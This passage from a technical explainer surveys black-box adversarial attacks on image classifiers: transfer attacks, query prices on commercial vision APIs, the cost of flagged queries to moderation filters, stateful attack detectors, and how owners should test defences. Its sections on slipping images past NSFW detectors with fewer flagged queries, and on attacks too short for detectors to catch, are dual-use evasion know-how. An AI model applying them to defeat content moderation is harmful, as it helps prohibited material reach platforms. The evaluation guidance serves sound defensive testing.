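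where |g|₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and η is the step size. Without the running total, the attack tends to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other models don't share.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. They mostly used a ResNet-50 to make the adversarial images, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. Averaged over the seven other undefended classifiers, the basic attack without a running total succeeded on 19.6% of images, and MI-FGSM on 34.3%. The paper's published averages also include the ResNet-50.

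The best attacks do far better. Most compute the gradient on many altered copies of the image, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact view, or on altered versions of the surrogate. These are the average success rates of five such attacks, with and without a chosen target class:

| Attack | What it varies | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Operations applied to the surrogate, with random perturbations | 96.5% | 23.7% |
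| L2T | A learned mix of image transformations | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | Shuffled and rotated blocks | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | Local warping | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| STM | Artistic style | 79.3% | 15.1% |

The budget of 16/255 is about a quarter larger than the 0.05 used in most of the ImageNet tests described earlier, so these success rates would probably be lower at 0.05. Even so, an attack can make an undefended classifier fail on most images without querying it.

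Success depends heavily on how similar the two models are, as *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) also notes. MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 57.9% of images but a ViT on only 14.5%. Building the adversarial images on four convolutional networks at once raised the success rate on the ViT to 32.2%.

Adversarial training gives much more protection. The adversarially trained classifier in the benchmark mislabelled about 40% of images under nearly every attack, including the weakest. Since Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, most of these errors were probably on images that the classifier would have mislabelled without an attack. OPS was the main exception among attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50, with 60.9% of images mislabelled.

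### Why targeted transfer is harder

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can end in any of 999 wrong classes. It works on both the surrogate and the target if neither model assigns the image to the correct class, even if they assign it to different wrong ones. Cai and colleagues explain that such an attack can succeed by disrupting the features that a network extracts, without pushing them in a particular direction. A targeted attack has to reach one specific class, so the features that make the surrogate choose that class must also make the target choose it.

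The five attacks in the table show the difference, even though Wang and colleagues gave the targeted versions 300 steps instead of 10. Four of them lost half to four fifths of their success rate, or more, while L2T lost less than a tenth. Everywhere Attack was designed for targeted use, and Wang and colleagues name it the best of its group, but it averaged 54.0% on the same seven classifiers, well below L2T. Against the adversarially trained classifier, Everywhere Attack and L2T each succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

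### The four families compared

The success rates below come from tests with different datasets, perturbation budgets and targets, so they show what each family of attacks can do but can't be used to rank the families. All are for undefended classifiers. The score-based figures are from Dashtbani and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

| Family | What the attacker needs | Typical queries per image | Success | Needs a consistent loss trend? |
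|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based (Square Attack, NES) | Scores | About 70 to 1,600 | 79% to 100%, untargeted | Yes |
| Surrogate-assisted (BASES, QueryNet) | Scores, plus similar models or many images to attack together | 1 to 25; about 70 to 160 for older methods | 96% to 100% for BASES, targeted | Partly; BASES also works with labels alone |
| Decision-based (HopSkipJump, SQBA) | Labels | Hundreds to thousands; about 100 with a good surrogate | 61% to 86% for HopSkipJump after 1,000 queries, untargeted | No, but it needs consistent labels |
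| Transfer (MI-FGSM, L2T, OPS) | A similar model | None to build the image, one to submit it | 34% to 97% untargeted, 15% to 78% targeted | No |

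## What deployed classifiers reveal, charge for and detect

Every attack described so far needs a target that returns informative scores or consistent labels, or that at least resembles a model the attacker already has. Whether an attacker can get this depends on what the service returns for each image, what it charges for or penalises, and how closely it monitors its users. Attackers' past behaviour is also a guide, though a weaker one.

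### What a service returns

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues described three commercial products that returned different amounts of information. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, returned the probability that an image was "not safe for work", which mostly means nudity. Because there are only two classes, that number gives the attacker both scores. Google Cloud Vision returned up to ten labels with a confidence score for each, and the number of labels varied by image. Google Photos showed labels without scores.

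The Cloud Vision scores were not probabilities. For one altered photograph, the service returned "Dog" at 91%, "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%, "Snow" at 84% and six more labels at 50% to 70%, which adds up to 634%. An attacker can still try to push one label's score above another's if the service returns both. But the earlier method of subtracting logarithms to recover the logit gaps works only on softmax probabilities.

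Researchers sometimes disagree about what a service returns. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) lists Clarifai and Cloud Vision as services that return only a label, although Ilyas and colleagues had shown scores from Cloud Vision the year before. Services also change their responses over time, so the current documentation or the response to a single test image is better evidence of what a service returns than the threat model in any paper.

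Some services return a coarse rating. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, attacked a commercial NSFW detector that rated each image from 1 (highly unlikely to contain adult content) to 5 (highly likely). Most small changes to an image would leave such a coarse score the same. The researchers treated a rating of 4 or 5 as "flagged" and used an attack that needs only labels.

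Other classifiers have no public interface. A social media site may run one on every upload, and the attacker learns only whether the picture appeared. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would return confidence scores.

### What a query costs

In 2019, according to Chen, Carlini and Wagner, Cloud Vision cost $1.50 per 1,000 queries and allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. The table applies both figures to published query counts for ImageNet classifiers:

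| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries per image | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, untargeted | All scores | 74 (mean) | $0.11 | 2 seconds |
| RayS, untargeted | Label | 328 (median) | $0.49 | 11 seconds |
| NES, untargeted | All scores | 1,406 (mean) | $2.11 | 47 seconds |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | Label | 3,591 (median) | $5.39 | 2 minutes |
| NES, targeted | All scores | 11,550 (median) | $17.33 | 6 minutes |
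| NES, targeted | Top label and its score | 49,624 (median) | $74.44 | 28 minutes |
| NES, targeted | Label | 2.7 million (median) | $4,050 | 25 hours |

RayS is a decision-based attack for l-infinity budgets. It moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and flips the signs in one rectangle at a time to see whether that brings the decision boundary closer. Debenedetti and colleagues report the figures for RayS and HopSkipJump at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The other figures are for a budget of 0.05, which is about 60% larger, so the label-only attacks had the harder task.

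Price is therefore no obstacle to an untargeted attack on a single image. Clarifai charged more, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, but the first 2,500 predictions were free, enough to attack more than 30 images with Square Attack. These prices are several years old, but even at a hundred times the 2019 price, Square Attack would cost about $11 per image.

The table also shows that RayS needed only a few hundred queries with labels alone, which weakens the contrast Chen and colleagues draw between dozens of queries with scores and thousands without them. For an untargeted attack, withholding the scores would have added less than 40 cents per image to the attacker's costs at the 2019 price. Withholding them hinders a targeted attack far more. The median there rose from 11,550 queries to 2.7 million, although both figures date from 2018 and newer label-only attacks may do better.

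### When flagged images cost more

The price per query leaves out the largest cost of attacking a moderation system. An attacker who uploads a prohibited picture and gets caught may lose the account, while an ordinary holiday photograph has no such consequence. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure an attack by

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier labels as prohibited, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. They estimate the ratio from published rules. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in a single album. From rules like these, they conclude that a flagged query costs an attacker about 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

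The usual label-only attacks trigger many flags. On ImageNet, with the original class treated as prohibited content, 244 of the 328 RayS queries were flagged, as were 1,789 of the 3,591 HopSkipJump queries.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by approaching the decision boundary from the permitted side. Suppose the boundary lies along a line of 1,000 steps between a permitted image and a prohibited one. Binary search finds it in ten queries, about five of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the permitted end takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last is flagged. The slower search is better for an attacker who would accept more than about 120 unflagged queries in place of one flagged query.

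Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on the commercial NSFW detector with 200 images. To get half of them past the detector with changes of at most 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the modified version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. At seven violations per account, the ordinary attack would use 25 accounts and the modified one 12. The 311 queries would cost 47 cents at the 2019 Cloud Vision price, so accounts would be the main expense if each cost more than about four cents.

 

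Two later papers find this account of costs incomplete. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that Debenedetti and colleagues overlooked the cost of ordinary queries, and says their modified attacks can make millions of these for every hundred flagged ones. Much of their analysis does set that cost to zero. The objection is fair for their modified l2 attacks, which made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries as the originals, although their ImageNet figures imply roughly 200,000 ordinary queries per hundred flagged ones, not millions. It hardly applies to the modified RayS, which needed only 86 more queries than the original on the commercial detector. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects instead that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

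Score-based attacks look worst on this measure because they usually start from the prohibited image and submit only flagged images until they succeed. Debenedetti and colleagues call them "blatantly non-stealthy". But the penalty depends on the number of flagged queries, not their share. A Square Attack that succeeds on its 74th query has made 73 flagged queries, fewer than the 244 for RayS, though Square Attack used a larger perturbation budget. If a moderation system returned scores, penalties alone would not make this attack unattractive.

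Penalties also fail if the attacker can develop the attack elsewhere. The NSFW detector in the test was a paid service whose provider expected prohibited images and charged the same for every image. If a website relies on a detector that anyone can rent, an attacker can prepare the image using the rented detector and upload only the finished version to the website.

### How a service can notice an attack

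The images in a query attack are nearly copies of one another, and a service that keeps records can look for this. The detector built by Chen, Carlini and Wagner checks each account separately:

1. Convert each new image into a list of 256 numbers, using a network trained to give similar-looking images similar lists.
2. Find the 50 most similar images that the account has already submitted, and average their distances from the new one.
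3. If the average is below a threshold, report an attack, clear the account's history and close the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.
4. Otherwise, add the new list to the history.

They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause a false alarm if a user submitted them all in random order. They then ran two targeted, label-only attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. NES took 325,200 queries per image and caused 6,377 alarms. Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary towards the original photograph, took 14,720 queries and caused 288 alarms. Both attacks always succeeded, but an attacker who lost an account at every alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one image.

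Both results work out at one alarm every 51 queries. The detector cannot raise alarms more often, because each alarm clears the history and the next one needs 50 stored images. It therefore detects 100% of attacks but about 2% of queries. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a rival detector, criticises the low share of detected queries because it could let a persistent attacker with many accounts continue. It adds that the similarity network is hard to train, which had limited the method to small datasets such as CIFAR-10.

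The same design cannot detect an attack of 50 queries or fewer. Square Attack had a median of 11 queries on an undefended ImageNet classifier, and BASES averaged about two or three with its 20 surrogates. The detector therefore catches the slow attacks it was tested on much better than the fast ones now available. Comparing each image with fewer earlier ones would catch attacks sooner, but the threshold would have to be stricter to keep false alarms at 0.1%. Chen, Carlini and Wagner did not test score-based attacks, which they suspect would be harder to detect.

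If every query had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, an honest customer would have a 63% chance of at least one within 1,000 queries. The real figure should be lower for customers with short histories, because a new image has fewer earlier ones to resemble. It could be much higher for someone who submits video frames or several shots of the same scene. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this conflict between catching attackers and avoiding false alarms, and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of such detectors.

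Later detectors look for other patterns. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) analyses how queries change from one to the next, rather than only how similar the images are. Attackers have weakened some detectors by adapting to them.

Even an imperfect detector can make a slow attack much more expensive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that their best attack would cost about $20 per image without the detector and about $1,500 if the attacker had to avoid every alarm on a single account. This assumes that the service stores each user's last 10,000 queries, which would have cost the service less than a tenth of a cent per user per month. Fu and colleagues point out that detection forces attackers to use fewer queries. That favours attacks that use a second model, including transfer attacks, which leave no series of queries to detect.

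### Tests on commercial services

The best-known demonstration is Ilyas and colleagues' attack on Google Cloud Vision. Using their method for incomplete scores, they made an image that the service gave the top label "Dog", although every pixel value was within 0.1 of the corresponding value in a photograph of skiers.

This showed that a targeted attack could work on a large commercial classifier with an unknown list of labels and incomplete scores. It is weaker evidence of how easily such attacks succeed, because the paper presents only one photograph, gives no query count for it, and allows twice the perturbation used in its ImageNet tests. The service also still returned "Snow", "Winter" and "Ice", so software that checked for any of those labels would have worked as before.

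Other tests used more images. In one, BASES changed the top label on Cloud Vision for 91 of 100 images. Ilyas and colleagues describe a much earlier transfer attack on Clarifai that succeeded with only 18% of its images, partly because it had to produce a chosen label rather than any new one.

The test on the NSFW detector reveals the most about practical obstacles. Debenedetti and colleagues found the service much harder to evade than the classifiers they could run themselves. They allowed noticeable changes of 32/255, compared with 8/255 in their other tests. They think the service was harder to evade mainly because real services accept only images with whole colour levels. RayS normally measures distances to the boundary in steps of 0.001, about a quarter of a level, so it can no longer detect most of its small improvements. The researchers did not want to collect real pornography, so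 they used ImageNet photographs that another classifier had rated as NSFW, and results on actual prohibited content might differ.

These tests show that commercial classifiers have been vulnerable, but they cannot show how any current service would perform. A company can replace the model behind an interface without changing anything else a customer sees.

### What attackers do

Researchers ran all of these tests. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against more sophisticated attacks. Its authors include academics and staff from Meta and Norton.

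*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, and argues that blind changes, made without queries, are more practical. This conclusion applies only partly to image classifiers, because many of them are open to outside queries and intrusion detectors are not.

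*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may avoid gradients but suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best. This is essentially random search, the method behind Square Attack. The slogan about gradients is therefore a stronger objection to NES than to the most efficient score-based attacks.

The lack of known cases is also hard to interpret, because a faintly altered picture that gets past a filter looks like an ordinary classifier error, and a company has little reason to publish it. Crude attacks are easier to recognise, so they are probably overrepresented among known attacks. Still, the published tests on commercial services do not show that score-based attacks are common in practice.

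### Which attack is realistic for a given service

Score-based attacks are arguably the main threat because they need only what honest users already receive. Chen and colleagues argue that a useful classifier has to return scores to indicate when it is likely to be wrong, and that an attacker can then succeed without training data or a second model. Javeri and colleagues make the same case for classifiers that must return confidence scores. The argument is convincing for a paid image-labelling service, but weaker where the person who needs the scores is not the person who submits the image. For example, a self-driving car's software can use the scores for its camera images without showing them to anyone outside the car.

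The risk to such a service depends mainly on whether an outsider can submit chosen images and read scores precise enough to reveal small improvements. If so, Square Attack is realistic and costs only cents, unless the service alters its scores or detects the attack within the first few dozen queries.

Label-only and transfer attacks are better suited to systems, such as content filters, that reveal little more than whether an image passed. Chen, Carlini and Wagner consider label-only access the most realistic black-box setting, and the query count for RayS shows that a label-only attack need not be slow. The choice between the two attacks depends on how many flagged images the service allows before it closes an account, and on the price of a new account. If the service allows seven and accounts are cheap, an attacker can afford a label-only attack. If it closes accounts quickly and new ones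 are expensive, a transfer attack makes more sense, provided that images made using publicly available models also fool the target.

The third position, that most attackers will use cruder means, is strongest when the attacker doesn't care which image the classifier gets wrong. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that their CIFAR-10 classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who wanted any mistake could expect to find one after about 13 unaltered images. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system, and another part may be easier to attack.

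Whether an attacker needs an optimisation algorithm depends mainly on how often unaltered or simply edited images already get past the classifier. If a filter misses one prohibited picture in ten, a spammer with a thousand pictures doesn't need such an algorithm. Someone who must get one particular picture past the filter does, and will choose the attack according to what the service returns and how quickly it closes accounts.

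## Testing a classifier and reading the result

The owner of a classifier can test it under better conditions than an outside attacker has. The owner's queries cost almost nothing and don't risk getting an account closed, and the owner can switch off the defence or inspect the model. The procedure below uses these advantages and leaves the most demanding attacks until last.

### Setting the terms and choosing the images

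The tester first writes down what the attacker sees (all scores, the top few or only the label, and how many decimal places any scores have), what the attacker knows about the defence, whether the attack must produce a particular wrong label, and the limits on queries and perturbation size. A tester who sets these terms after seeing the results can choose ones that make the classifier look more robust than it is.

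Attack budgets can be compared only when they are in the same units. Javeri and colleagues list an l2 budget of 1,275 for Bandits and 5 for Square Attack on ImageNet. These budgets are equal because the first uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and the second uses values from 0 to 1. The query budget should count queries, not rounds, since an attack that averages ten readings uses ten queries for each image it tries.

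Test images should be ones the classifier labels correctly without an attack, because an image that is already mislabelled would count as an instant success for the attack. Fu and colleagues use 1,000 such ImageNet images, one from each class, so that no easy class dominates the result. If a defence adds noise to the image, the tester also has to measure the classifier's errors with no attack running. In Fu and colleagues' test, input noise of 0.02 alone made the WideResNet mislabel 4.2% of images it had labelled correctly without noise.

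Every success rate should use the same denominator. If a classifier labels 955 of 1,000 sampled images correctly and 445 attacks succeed, the success rate is 44.5% of all the images but 46.6% of the 955 worth attacking. Dashtbani and colleagues may have switched between the two. They report that Square Attack succeeded against the wider random scaling on 44.5% of images within 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, and on 46.17% within 10,000. Nearly all their figures for the three smaller budgets are exact multiples of 0.1%, as expected when dividing by 1,000, but those for the largest budget are not. Some or all of the rise from 44.5% to 46.17% may therefore come from a change of denominator.

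### Two plain attacks and a control

The tester then runs one random-search attack and one gradient-estimation attack, such as Square Attack and NES under an l-infinity budget. The tester should run each attack on an undefended copy of the classifier first. If an attack fails there, its settings are wrong or its query budget is too small, and its failure against the defended classifier is not evidence that the defence works.

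Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack because Bandits and SignHunter were too weak in their initial tests to give meaningful results. Dropping those two attacks was reasonable at 2,500 queries, but using only Square Attack leaves out NES, a gradient-estimation attack that often does better against random scores. A tester with no query fees can raise the budget until the gradient-estimation attack works on the undefended copy of the classifier, then use the same budget on the defended one.

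A second control is to repeat the attack with a larger perturbation budget. Every image allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1, so the larger budget cannot make the classifier harder to fool. Yet when Dashtbani and colleagues raised the budget from 0.05 to 0.1, the success rate of Bandits against the wider random scaling fell from 1.56% to 0.52% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 2.7% to 1.7% on VGG-16. Square Attack's success rate on the same defended ResNet-18 rose from 43% to 85%. The low rates for Bandits were therefore due to its search failing, and are weak evidence of how many images an attacker could alter successfully.

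### Success against queries

For each image, the tester should record every loss reading and the query at which the attack first succeeded. They can then plot the share of images fooled against the number of queries, up to the maximum allowed.

If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack ran out of queries, and the result holds only for that query budget. A flat curve is harder to interpret because the remaining images may have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or the attack may be stuck. The later steps help tell these explanations apart.

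If the defence can change the label, the tester should also save each successful image and submit it again, perhaps 20 times. The tester should fix a rule in advance, such as counting an image only if more than half of the repeated labels are wrong, so that chance errors don't inflate the success rate.

### Why average queries mislead

The average number of queries is a poor substitute for the curve because it usually leaves out failed attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues report that Bandits fooled the undefended ResNet-18 on every image, using 213 queries on average. With the wider random scaling, it succeeded on only 1.56% of images, or about 15, using 4.4 queries on average. The second average is so low because it covers only images on which almost any change would fool the classifier. Without the success rates, a reader could conclude that the defence made the attack almost fifty times faster.

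The table shows how much the picture changes if each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the full budget:

| Attack on the ResNet-18 | Scores | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Undefended | 100% | 213 | 213 |
| Bandits | Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 1.56% | 4.4 | 9,844 |
| Square Attack | Undefended | 100% | 115 | 115 |
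| Square Attack | Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.05% | 92 | 5,735 |
| NES | Undefended | 99.48% | 347 | 397 |
| NES | Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.03% | 1,389 | 3,711 |

NES withstands the defence best of the three attacks, but counting only successes makes it look like the only one the defence slows. The last column ranks the attacks correctly, but it still understates how many queries the failed images would have needed, because that number is unknown. Similarly, when an attack fails on more than half of the images, we know only that its median exceeds 10,000 queries.

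### Averaging and changing direction

Next, the tester repeats the attacks with averaged readings, and then again with a search direction that switches whenever progress stalls. The total number of queries should match that of the plain attack.

A test needs both versions, averaging and switching direction, as Javeri and colleagues found when they added them to Square Attack on an ImageNet ViT-B/16. Against AAA-sine, averaging succeeded on 21.9% of images and switching on 40.5%. Against random scaling, averaging succeeded on 36.2% and switching on 23.6%. AAA-sine would therefore have seemed the safer defence to a tester who tried only averaging, but the weaker one to a tester who tried only switching.

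The adapted versions do not replace the plain attack, because they waste queries when the scores are accurate. They are also only a minimum test of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) sets out general principles for designing an attack around a particular defence, and a tool by Yao and colleagues (2021) automates the design. Fu and colleagues cite both, but add that most successful work of this kind assumes full access to the model and that adaptive black-box attacks remain largely unexplored. There is therefore no standard set of attacks that is enough to test every defence. If the defence follows a known formula, the tester should try to reverse the formula and attack the recovered loss.

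### Attacks that do not depend on the scores

A label-only attack can show whether a flat curve reflects a robust classifier or misleading scores. If the score-based attacks stall but the label-only attack fools the classifier on many more images within the same perturbation budget, the classifier was vulnerable on those images despite the flat curve. If the label-only attack also fails, the result is less clear, because such attacks can need thousands of queries.

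The full-access attack is the strongest check because it can work out how to change the image without queries. The tester has to build the altered image using the model's original logits and then submit it to the defended classifier. Chen and colleagues warn that AAA would raise accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks for measuring worst-case robustness, "in an undesirable manner". The defence changes the slopes that such attacks follow but leaves the decision boundary almost where it was, so the higher accuracy would not mean that the classifier was more robust.

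A full-access attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. If the full-access attack fools the classifier on fewer images than Square Attack does, the tester has run it badly or the defence is still distorting the gradients it uses. If it succeeds on many more images, adversarial examples exist that the score-based attacker failed to find, and the classifier's protection depends on giving that attacker misleading scores.

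A test should include surrogate-assisted attacks if a real attacker could obtain or train a suitable second model. In Chen and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10, the surrogate-assisted attack QueryNet reduced AAA's accuracy to 49.6% in 2,500 queries, compared with 80.6% for Square Attack.

### Reporting the worst result

The main reported accuracy should come from the most successful attack, which in that test means 49.6% instead of 80.6%. The tester can do better still by combining the attacks image by image, counting the classifier as wrong on an image if any attack succeeded.

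Counting an image as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds on it can give a much higher success rate than any single attack. Javeri and colleagues tested Gradient Confusion Defense on ViT-B/16 with three attacks. Plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, averaging on 24.0% and switching direction on 30.1%. The combined rate would be 33.8% if the other two attacks fooled only images that plain Square Attack also fooled, and 87.9% if no image was fooled by more than one attack. The published totals are not enough to narrow this range, so the tester should record each attack's result on every image.

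Combining attacks also takes more queries. An attacker who runs three attacks of 1,000 queries each needs a budget of 3,000, and the report should state that figure. The full-access result belongs on a separate line because an attacker with full access has different information.

### Signs that something is wrong

Some faults can be found before the final results. A useful first check is to submit one unaltered image 20 times and see whether the classifier's output changes.

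| What the tester sees | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The same image gets different scores but the same label | Random scaling, or noise too small to change the label | Average the readings. Check whether the ratios between logit gaps stay constant, which would point to scaling |
| The same image gets different labels | Noise on the image, inside the network or on the scores | Measure errors without an attack, and resubmit every successful image |
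| Success stops rising early, but a label-only attack succeeds | The scores mislead the attacker, and the decision boundary is weak | Switch direction, or try to recover the true loss |
| The loss never moves | Rounding or saturation | Ask for more decimals, use logarithms of the probabilities and try larger changes |
| Success is still rising when the queries run out | The query budget is too small to show the limit | Raise the budget, or state clearly that the result stops there |
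| The attack also fails on the undefended copy | Poor settings or a fault in the test code | Fix the attack before testing the defence |
| Success falls as the perturbation budget grows | The search has broken down | Retune the attack or use another one |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a service may store its answer to a repeated image, which would hide any randomness in its scores. The tester can check for this by changing one pixel value by a single level. This should barely change the loss, so a large jump suggests fresh randomness or a rule like the one in Dashed Line Defense. If the jump recurs each time the tester switches between the two images, a fixed rule is more likely, although stored answers could produce the same pattern.

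### How many images are enough

Even a sound test gives an uncertain figure, because a different sample of images would give a slightly different one. For a success rate p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 images and a measured rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about twice that on either side of the measured rate, so the true rate could plausibly be between 47% and 53%. With 100 images, the range widens to about 40% to 60%. If an attack fails on all 100 images, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no successes in 100 images about one time in twenty.

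Comparing two defences adds the uncertainty of both. If each has a success rate near 50% on a separate sample of 1,000 images, a gap of less than about 4.4 points could easily be chance. Several published rankings rest on smaller gaps:

- Javeri and colleagues mark Gradient Confusion Defense as the best against l-infinity Bandits on ViT-B/16, with a success rate of 21.94% compared with 22.28% for AAA-sine. The gap amounts to about three images.
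- Dashtbani and colleagues report that Square Attack succeeded on 43.05% of images against the wider random scaling and 45.80% against AAA-sine on the ResNet-18. That gap alone settles nothing. But random scaling also did better on their other three classifiers, by 5 to 9 points, so it probably does have an advantage against the plain attack.
- In Fu and colleagues' annealing tests, the mirror-image version of AAA and Dashed Line Defense are between 0.8 and 2.2 points apart on all three classifiers.

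Testing both defences on the same images usually makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which the outcomes differ matter. Suppose the outcomes differ on 100 of 1,000 images, with the attack beating only defence A on 60 and only defence B on 40. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √100/1,000, or 1 point. This is borderline evidence that defence A is weaker, whereas a 2-point gap between separate samples could easily be due to chance. Readers can rarely do this calculation for a published test, because papers tend to report totals rather than the outcome for each image.

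Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. Dashtbani and colleagues measured 43.05% success for Square Attack against the wider random scaling on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but 53.0% on all 10,000 test images. That gap is about six standard errors, so it almost certainly comes from something other than the choice of images, such as different settings or a different denominator for the success rate. The tester should repeat the whole test with new random draws, because both the attack and the defence may involve chance.

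### When two papers can be compared

*SoK*, by Suya and colleagues, covers pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks. Like *Back in Black*, it stresses that the assumptions behind a result matter. *Back in Black* argues that success rates are comparable only if the attackers in both tests had the same access and constraints. When the tests involve a defence, its settings have to match as well.

AAA on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet shows what can happen otherwise. Chen and colleagues report 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack, while Dashtbani and colleagues report a 46.4% success rate. To compare them, one first has to convert the accuracy. The classifier started at 94.84%, so the attack succeeded on

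1 − 80.59/94.84 = 15%

of the images it had labelled correctly. The second figure is still three times as high, but the tests differ in at least four ways:

| | Chen and colleagues | Dashtbani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of AAA | Mirror image | Sine |
| Period of the defence | 6 | 4 |
| l-infinity budget | 8/255 | 12.75/255 |
| Query budget | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The query budget probably explains little, because on the ResNet-18, Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine rose by only about 2 points between 2,000 and 10,000 queries. The version may not explain much either, since the two versions differed by only 3 points of accuracy against the plain attack in Chen and colleagues' own tests with 100 queries. The most likely causes are therefore the larger perturbation budget and the shorter period. Chen and colleagues note that a longer period makes it harder for an attacker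 to jump out of an interval.

Javeri and colleagues also set the period to 4, while Fu and colleagues used 6. Results reported for "AAA-sine" therefore come from two different defences. Before comparing two figures, a reader should check the classifier, the images, the attacker's goal, both budgets, the attack's code and settings, the defence's settings, and whether each figure is a success rate or an accuracy.

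### Robustness against distorted confidence

A defence that lowers the success rate may still be a bad choice if it damages the scores for honest users. The tester should also measure how much it damages the scores on unaltered images, but the common measures can disagree. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Dashtbani and colleagues found that the narrower random scaling moved the probabilities by an average l2 distance of 0.022, slightly less than the 0.024 for logit noise. But the scaling raised the calibration error by about half, while logit noise left it almost unchanged.

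The choice between these measures depends on what users do with the scores. Suppose a hospital sends an image to a doctor whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.9. A two-class image with a logit margin of 1.5 has a true confidence of 0.82, so a doctor should see it. Random scaling pushes the confidence above 0.9 whenever the multiplier exceeds about 1.46. With multipliers drawn from 0.5 to 10, this happens in 90% of queries, so the doctor usually doesn't see the image. The most useful measurement for this hospital is the share of images that scaling moves to the wrong side of 0.9.

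Once the tester has a measure that reflects the actual use, a defence that does worse on both that measure and attack success is easy to reject, but other choices involve a trade-off. On Javeri and colleagues' ViT-B/16, the highest success rate among the three Square Attack results was 40.5% against AAA-sine and 33.8% against Gradient Confusion Defense. However, Gradient Confusion Defense changed the returned probabilities about twice as much in their ImageNet measurements. A photo-sorting service whose users look only at the label might accept the larger change to lower the attack's success rate by about 7 points. The hospital probably should not, especially as neither figure includes an attack designed for Gradient Confusion Defense.
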